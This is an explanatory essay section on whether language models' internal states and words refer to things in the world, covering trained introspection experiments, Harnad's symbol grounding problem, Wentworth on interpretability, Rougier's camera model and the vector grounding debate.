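Training can make reports much more reliable. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect and name concepts injected at a single token. It reached 85% accuracy with no false alarms, and the skill extended to concepts not in its training. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites another trained model that detected 95.5% of injections, but warns that such training may create a mechanism for the task rather than reveal one the model already had. In Abrahamsen's terms, the model may have gained a new reader for states it already had.

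Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found something closer to redescription. They trained models to make decisions that followed certain preferences, without training them to describe those preferences. With sustained training, some models began to describe them accurately. Over the same period, the preferences came to be represented in earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this gave the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words access to them.

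As in Karmiloff-Smith's account, the knowledge first guided behaviour and only later became available for report. The resemblance is limited because ordinary training moved the preferences and the network did not start the process itself. But it suggests a network can make its content available to more of its own processes without anyone adding a module or a label.

A state that one process in a network can use may not be available to another. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected states associated with pain into language models. A state could change a model's behaviour, and a decoder could still read it at the point where the model formed its answer. With training, the model could also name the state without error. Without that training, only one test produced more reports of the state than matched controls did, by 2.2 percentage points. The state was in a form that the model could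 use, but the model did not use it to answer questions about itself.

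## What makes any symbol mean something in the world

Symbols need grounding, a connection to the things they are about, as much as vectors do. Suppose a researcher adds a vector for bread to a language model's activations and the model answers "bread". Both the vector and the word seem to be about bread, but something has to connect the list of numbers and the string of letters to the bread in a kitchen. People who say that networks have only implicit meaning often assume that symbols already have this connection.

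### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Suppose someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition they look up gives them only more characters to look up.

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) asks how many words a reader must already know to learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions. An imaginary four-word dictionary shows why it matters which words those are.

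| Word | Main word in its definition |
|---|---|
| Light | Sun |
| Sun | Light |
| Day | Sun |
| Noon | Day |

Someone who has seen light and knows its name can learn "sun", then "day", then "noon". Knowing only "noon" isn't enough to learn any of the others, because "day" depends on "sun", and "sun" and "light" define each other.

In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad says that someone who knows about 1,000 words can learn the rest of a real dictionary from its definitions. He calls this indirect grounding. The first words need direct grounding, which for Harnad means being able to recognise and handle the things they refer to.

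A symbolic program has the same problem as the person with the dictionary. MYCIN's RULE036 concludes that an organism is bacteroides. If someone replaced "bacteroides" with "X17" throughout the program, MYCIN would reach the same conclusions by the same steps, and only its printouts would be harder to understand. The string has to be the same each time and different from other strings, but it doesn't have to be a word doctors know. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) makes the same point about a book, whose symbols mean something to its readers but nothing to the book.

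RULE036 is still explicit for MYCIN, but its connection to actual bacteria depends on the doctors who examine the samples, type in the results and act on the advice.

Harnad's own solution was to connect symbols to representations of what the senses receive, including the features that members of a category share, as the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). He expected neural networks to be good at learning these representations, which a symbolic system could then use. The networks would therefore help give the symbols their meaning, even though networks and symbolic systems are usually contrasted.

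### Renaming the sprinkler

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, applies a similar argument to interpretability in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. Wentworth's example is a causal model, a diagram of what influences what. In it, the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery.

The calculations don't use the names that make the diagram look easy to interpret. The same mathematics could describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep, and how sleep affects their work the next day. If random strings replaced the names, the model would make the same predictions, but a reader would no longer know what they were about.

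Wentworth thinks interpretability is mainly about connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world. A variable called "tree" therefore needs the same checks as a neuron that seems to detect trees. Wentworth even sees an advantage in networks, because nobody is tempted to assume they already know what an unlabelled unit represents.

Suppose the sprinkler variable gets its value from the timer that controls the sprinkler. If someone shuts off the water, the timer stays on, and the variable's value is still "on". The variable tracks the timer, although its name is "sprinkler".

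However, the same example shows an advantage of hand-built models. If the model wrongly predicts a wet sidewalk, its owner can trace the prediction back to the sprinkler variable and then to the timer. Because a person named the variable and chose the source of its value, the owner knows what it was supposed to represent and can check whether it does. In a network trained end to end on weather records, the owner would first have to find out whether anything represented the sprinkler.

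A model's size also affects how easily people can interpret it. One reply to Wentworth compares a probabilistic model with five unlabelled parameters to a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same problem. The small model is clearly easier to interpret. But if the models had a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, people would struggle to understand either. A probabilistic model that large would also have to learn most of its structure from data, so nobody would have chosen its labels.

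Wentworth is right that a readable name doesn't establish what a variable represents, but the post's title is too strong. Interpretability also includes following how a system gets from one step to the next, which is usually easier with small hand-built models. A deliberately chosen name also gives people a specific claim to test.

### Symbols that need not stand for anything

If a program works just as well with random strings, perhaps an item doesn't have to stand for something to be a symbol. *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (Rosenbloom, 2023) defines a computational symbol as an atom, an item that contains no smaller symbols and differs from other such items. A symbol may combine with others or stand for something, but it doesn't have to.

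Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, proposed the more demanding theory that a system can be generally intelligent if and only if it is a physical symbol system. In such a system, symbols combine into expressions, which can stand for objects or processes. The success of neural networks seems to count against this theory. Rosenbloom replaces it with the hypothesis that general intelligence requires a *hybrid* symbol system, in which symbols can carry numbers, and argues that neural networks are such systems.

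Rosenbloom's example is a small network that receives a word as six numbers and returns another word in the same form. Each input unit is a symbol, and its activation is a number attached to it. Together, the input units and their activations stand for a word such as "Allen", which stands for Newell. A hidden unit stands for a procedure, adding up the inputs and transforming the total, rather than for an object. Separate processes outside the network turn words into numbers and numbers back into words.

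This definition makes it easier to call a network a symbol system, but we then learn less about meaning from calling it one. The six numbers stand for "Allen" only because an outside process encodes words as numbers. Rosenbloom's view that hidden units have no fixed meanings fits some networks better than others. Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for Texas affected its answers as one would expect from their label, although each feature was a direction across many units.

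### A camera that looks at fruit

Another way to study grounding is to build a system with no ready-made symbols and see what it can do. Rougier (2009), in *Implicit and explicit representations*, explains why this is difficult. An earlier network by Rougier and colleagues learned to sort cards by colour, shape or size, using only feedback on whether each choice was right. It developed a representation of colour that it could use in several tasks. But the researchers had given it one input unit for red, another for big, and so on, so its concept of colour depended on categories they had supplied.

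To avoid this, Rougier sets three conditions.

- *Distributed* means that no single unit holds the information accurately. To represent a number between 0 and 1, for example, each of many units could have its own preferred value and show how far the number is from it.
- *Asynchronous* means that units don't wait for a shared signal to update, since such a signal would require a central supervisor.
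- *Numerical* means that each unit always performs the same continuous calculation. It has no "if" instruction that would let it choose between calculations.

Rougier's first model under these conditions used a simple camera pointed at fruit on a table. The camera's picture went to an input map of 40 by 40 units, which passed it to a focus map of the same size. Units in the focus map competed until one patch of activity remained, at the position of one piece of fruit. The patch stayed on that piece even when the fruit moved or other objects appeared.

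Researchers could interpret the patch as the model's focus of attention. Rougier argues that this interpretation was only "in the eye of the beholder", because no other part of the model used the focus map. An observer who knew how to decode the map could find the information there, much as one could find ear shape in the cat-and-dog classifier's hidden values.

Connecting the focus map to the camera's motors gave the patch a use. The horizontal movement was

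movement = Σ (position × activity) / Σ activity − 0.5

where position runs from 0 at the left of the map to 1 at the right. If the patch is centred at 0.8, the movement is 0.3, so the camera turns right, towards the fruit. But a builder could reverse the wiring, so that the same patch gives −0.3 and the camera turns away. Rougier concludes that nobody can interpret the patch without considering the body it controls.

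That conclusion is only partly right. With either wiring, the patch appears wherever the fruit is in the picture, so it carries the same information about the fruit's position. But the system uses that information differently, and might turn towards the fruit in one case and away from it in the other. What a state is about may therefore depend on both what causes it and what it does.

The second model added a working-memory map, which tracked the places the model had already attended to, and an inhibition map, which stopped the focus from returning to them. The model could then attend to one object after another without repeating any, and without a supervisor directing it.

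Other parts of the model now used the position of the focus, so it could count as explicit for them. Rougier still calls the model's knowledge implicit. An observer might take the patch to mean "this" or "object", but nothing in the model represents it that way, and the model can't manipulate such a concept to communicate with anyone. This is close to Karmiloff-Smith's view that knowledge can guide a skill before it becomes available for other purposes.

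Rougier's conditions also leave some choices to the builder. The builder had already decided what would count as an object, because the camera detected only one colour intensity and the fruit appeared as bright patches on a plain background.

### From meaningless symbols to meaningless vectors

A language model learns only from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call its version of Harnad's problem the vector grounding problem. The problem is to explain how vectors that a model handles purely as numbers can be about things in the world without depending on people to interpret them.

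In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem with a story in which two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An extremely clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and starts replying to one of the people. It has never connected the signal for "coconut" with a coconut, so its replies seem to mean something only to the person who reads them.

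Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people use "grounding" for at least five different relations.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Images, sounds or movements represented in the same system |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's understanding of the word |
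| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem. Linking the word "dog" to an internal image of a dog doesn't connect the word to dogs, because the image needs that connection too. Links to other words or stored facts raise the same question. When two speakers agree on how to use a word, they rely on the word already having some connection to the world.

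Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for reference from theories of mental representation in animals. First, a state must carry information about something through a chain of causes. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information, which gives it the function of doing so. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive. In the same way, some neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges. Having a function makes error possible, because a neuron that responds when there is no edge fails to perform its function.

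Language models can meet the first condition indirectly. People write about dogs because they have seen or heard about them, so patterns in text carry information about dogs. People also learn indirectly. Most have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because they have learned about it from others.

The second condition is harder to meet, because training on text selects states that help predict the next word. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Suppose people compare two answers and prefer the one that correctly places the Eiffel Tower in Paris. Training then makes such answers more likely and strengthens the internal states that help produce them. These states acquire the function of carrying information about the world, because success depends on where the tower is. The model can still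 make mistakes, as the edge detectors can.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about whether text prediction alone is enough. Their best example is a network that learned to predict Othello moves without seeing a board. When researchers changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in the network's activations, its predictions changed to fit the new board. Knowing the state of the board helps the network predict the next move, so training would favor these internal states. Most text follows much looser rules than a board game, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the argument to work only in limited domains.

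### Two identical networks

The second condition has an odd consequence. Imagine that a computer assigns random weights to a new network and, by chance, they match those of a fully trained chatbot. The two networks would give the same answers and have the same activations, but Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the random network's states refer to nothing, because no training selected them. Even a little further training could begin to give those states functions.

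If this is right, nobody can establish reference by examining activations alone, because a probe, a dictionary of features or an intervention would give the same results on both networks. Researchers would also need to know how each network learned.

The case also makes it less clear what reference explains. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether language models could be just as successful without referential grounding. By construction, the random network would be just as successful. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that the trained network's history explains why it succeeds, while the random network succeeds by luck. This reply is reasonable, but it means that reference helps explain how a network acquired its abilities more than how it uses them at a given moment.

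Another objection, from the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, is that language models are already impressive before anyone trains them on human preferences, so it would be strange if such a small final step made the difference between having meaning and having none. However, one part of training could make a model capable while another gives its states a function.

### Whether a model can borrow its connection to the world

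*Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* published the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* in February 2026. The debate has continued since the first version, and much of the disagreement is about whether a model can inherit reference from people.

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argue that a language model's words can refer to things in the world. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him or knowing much about him, because they belong to a community that uses the name for him. If a language model belongs to that community, its use of "Peano" refers to Peano too.

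*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that membership in a linguistic community isn't enough. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they got it from. If language models have no intentions, they can't borrow names. This is a serious objection to Mandelkern and Linzen, but it has less force against Coelho Mollo and Millière, whose conditions concern the causes and functions of internal states. They don't claim that a model understands its words or intends anything by them.

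Harnad rejects their solution for a different reason. He argues that text can provide indirect grounding only for someone who already has enough direct grounding. Blind people can learn about colour from other people's descriptions because they understand many of the words through their own experience. A language model has no direct grounding, so in Harnad's view its words have meaning for its users but not for the model.

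*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2023; posted 2026) questions the comparison between language models and animals. A frog that strikes at shadows instead of flies goes hungry, so its success depends directly on flies. A chatbot's success in training depends on whether people approve of its answers. If those people wrongly believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would reward the answer "Sydney". Cojocariu concludes that a language model gets its connection to the world from the people who rate it.

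The Sydney case shows that such training selects for agreement with people, and for accuracy only when those people are right. But animals have imperfect connections to the world too. A frog may strike at a pellet because it looks like a fly, yet philosophers don't usually conclude that its visual states represent nothing. The difference may therefore be one of degree, depending on how reliably training rewards accuracy.

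Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, takes the middle position that language models may have a derivative kind of reference that depends on human language. For Rhee, referring to Paris involves a range of abilities, such as distinguishing Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accepting corrections and keeping to the topic. Training turns traces of these practices in text into patterns in a model's weights and activations. Rhee treats features for particular places and people as indirect evidence of reference. Such features show that a model organises its information around things people talk about, but an opponent can accept this and still deny that the model refers to those things.

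Robots are a more promising test because their success depends less on anyone's opinion. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a 2026 blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from a combination of images, text, the robot's position and its actions. Some of these models' internal states survive training because they help the robot act successfully, for example by picking up a cup. Harnad also allows that a language model might be able to ground its words if it were an autonomous robot and could learn to recognise and handle enough things.

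*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models with images or sensor data still have only mediated access to the world. Mediated access can't be enough to rule out reference, since human perception also depends on eyes and nerves. The watermark problem is a stronger worry, since a robot might learn to respond to the table under the cups rather than to the cups.

### What modules can add to reference

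Attaching a module that has contact with the world doesn't automatically ground the other modules. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of a language model that translates instructions into commands for a separate robot body. The body moves among real cups, but the language model's state for "cup" gains no new connection to them if the robot's success doesn't affect the model's training.

However, modules can have different training histories. Suppose a builder trains an ear module on pictures labeled by ear shape, then connects it to a second module that decides whether the animal is a cat or a dog. Training has selected the ear module's output for carrying information about ears. If the builder instead keeps the same boundary between the modules but trains them together using only the answers "cat" and "dog", training selects whatever helps tell cats from dogs, whether or not it is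 ear shape.

For systems that combine a language model with memory, tools and sometimes a robot, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that philosophers may need a "more modular metasemantics", a theory in which different components get their contents in different ways. A memory record might get its content from the event that caused it, while a state in the language model gets its content from training. Dividing a system into parts would then help researchers work out which history gives each state its content. It would also make some tests easier, since researchers could show the ear module floppy-eared cats and pointy-eared dogs and look only at its output.

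Reference doesn't require dividing a network into modules. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about the Othello network, its states came to represent the board without anyone dividing it up. Rougier's second model had separate maps, which gave the focus of attention a use inside the system. But the patch carried information about fruit because the camera was pointing at the table.

A module's boundary also can't guarantee that its content matches a human word. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that networks represent features of the world that people have no concepts for. An ear module might respond to a mixture of ear shape and fur length that happens to separate the breeds in its training pictures. Its output could refer to a real property of animals, but "pointy ears" would be the wrong name for it.
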